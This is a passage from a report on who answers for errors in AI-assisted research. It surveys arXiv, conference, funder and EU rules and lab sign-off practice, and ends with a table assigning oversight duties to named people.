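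Even with all this, a competent reviewer would probably have missed the error, given the catch rates estimated earlier. Judging the postdoc on whether he did the checks he had agreed to do would be fairer than judging him on whether he found the mistake, but somebody has to write the checks down beforehand.

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) thinks that putting "humans in the loop" of an autonomous system treats people as an add-on. He would rather have AI verify and strengthen work that people do. The person who answers for a decision would then be the one who made it. This approach suits choosing a sample better than sorting thousands of job descriptions. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare the two approaches.

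### Penalties for unchecked output

Before 2026, few authors faced a penalty for failing to check an AI's work. Authors who submit unchecked model output to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before it suspends anyone, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. The reasoning, as 404 Media quotes it, is that nothing in such a paper can be trusted. After the year, authors can apply for reinstatement, but some must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers.

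arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main penalty to the collaboration itself, although it may also suspend the person who submitted the paper. This is much the same problem that Levy raised, since joint responsibility is reasonable for five authors but hard to take literally for 3,000.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

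Machine-learning conferences have gone further. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had at least three people examine each 2026 submission with suspicious references. ICLR (2026) rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, though authors could appeal. It also had a policy of rejecting papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for the 2027 conference, requires every paper to include a section on AI use and lists common research tasks to help authors decide what to disclose.

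The NeurIPS board had been more lenient about the invented references in its 2025 papers. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) argues that this leniency tempts authors to keep testing how much responsibility they can hand to a model. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether penalties make authors check more carefully.

NeurIPS was strict in a different way with its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write most of the text themselves and could use AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing. After running submissions through an AI detector, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 (18.4%) and ask for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123. This rule concerns who wrote the text and has little to do with accuracy, since a researcher who writes every word of a paper herself can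 still misread the code 99.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the International Conference on Machine Learning reports that it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because authors who had agreed to review in connection with those papers broke the rules on using language models. Any co-authors presumably lost their paper too, without having done anything wrong. A group should therefore make sure that whoever reviews on its behalf knows the rules.

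None of these checks would have caught the survey paper, because its references were real and its text was tidy. A careless group could also pass most of them by running a reference checker and changing nothing else. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, whom Undark interviewed, proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and code of AI-produced research. Such audits would take far more work but would be much more likely to find a misread code.

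### Funders and European rules

Funders' rules on AI mostly concern grant applications. Many agencies limit or ban reviewers' use of AI because commercial tools can't guarantee confidentiality. The US National Institutes of Health prohibits reviewers from uploading review material to generative AI tools and, since September 2025, has also refused to consider applications that AI substantially developed. Who is accountable for a wrong result depends more on grant conditions and misconduct rules, under which the funder usually deals with the university.

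The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, are not binding. Under them, researchers remain ultimately responsible for their output. They should disclose substantial use of AI and avoid relying on it for sensitive tasks such as peer review. The Commission also asks universities to train their staff and keep track of how they use these tools.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A purpose-built research system like HLER might qualify. A general-purpose model probably doesn't, because it has many other uses. Whether the exemption applies makes little difference to human oversight for the survey group, because the Act's oversight requirements in Article 14 cover only high-risk systems, and cleaning survey data isn't on its list of high-risk uses.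 That can change if a system is used outside research, for instance when a hospital starts diagnosing patients with a model developed for a study.

Article 14 is still a useful model for a group's own rules. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The two articles cover control and information well but don't specify how much time a reviewer should get, so a group has to decide that itself.

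### Laboratories where sign-off is mandatory

For decades, laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals have named the person responsible for each study. Under the US rules for good laboratory practice, every study has one study director, who is responsible for how the laboratory conducts the study and for the interpretation and reporting of its results. The study director also signs and dates the final report. A quality assurance unit that is independent of the study inspects the work, and the laboratory's management must provide enough staff, equipment and other resources.

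Part 11, a separate set of US rules, covers electronic records and signatures. The system must keep a time-stamped audit trail, and changes must not hide earlier entries. Each signature belongs to one individual and shows the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An agent could prepare such a record but couldn't sign it.

If the survey had been a toxicity study, its director would have had to answer for the misread code, whether a person or an AI wrote the cleaning script. The audit trail would also show who approved the script and when. But making one person answer for everything could easily create a moral crumple zone. Management's duties reduce that risk, because a director without enough staff can point to a rule that management has broken. University groups rarely have equivalent rules, but they can write their own.

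### An assignment of duties

In *Be transparent*, the publisher Frontiers advises researchers not to delegate scientific judgement, ethical decisions or decisions about authorship to AI. It advises those who are unsure whether a workflow is acceptable to ask a supervisor, a research integrity officer, an ethics board or the journal. Taken literally, the first rule would forbid many of the workflows described so far, since an agent that proposes a sample already exercises some scientific judgement. A workable version would let the agent make proposals but require a named person to decide on them.

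A group can adapt the table below, replace each role with a name and have everyone sign it before the first run. It should revise the table whenever a person leaves or the model changes. The last column lists what each person needs to carry out their duty. If they don't get it, the duty passes to whoever failed to provide it, so that people aren't blamed for failures they had no means to prevent.

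| Duty | Who | What that person must have |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the whole paper, and start a correction within 30 days of confirming an error | Principal investigator | All data, code and logs, including those of people who have left |
| Decide what the agent may do and where the gates are | Principal investigator | Test results for the agent on the group's own tasks |
| Test the agent, record its version and limit its permissions | Workflow lead | Time to repeat the tests after every update, and the power to switch it off |
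| Approve the plan and the sample | Gate reviewer, with a deputy | Raw data, code and codebook, a written list of checks, agreed hours per review, and the power to reject |
| Answer for one part of the paper, including its references and numbers | The co-author named for that part | The source of every number and the full text of every reference |
| Review the result before release | A colleague who didn't run the analysis | The approved plan, all runs including failures, and the power to block release |
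| Disclose the use of AI | Corresponding author | A list of tools, versions and tasks from the decision records |
| Report a suspected error | Everyone, including students | A contact outside the group, and protection from retaliation |
| Keep instruments calibrated and stop unsafe runs | Facility manager | Measured conditions as well as commanded ones, and a manual stop |
| Train staff, negotiate with the supplier and investigate complaints | University | A budget, and an investigator who is independent of the group |
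| Report known faults, give notice of model changes and supply logs | Supplier | A contract that requires it; without one, the university must arrange a substitute |
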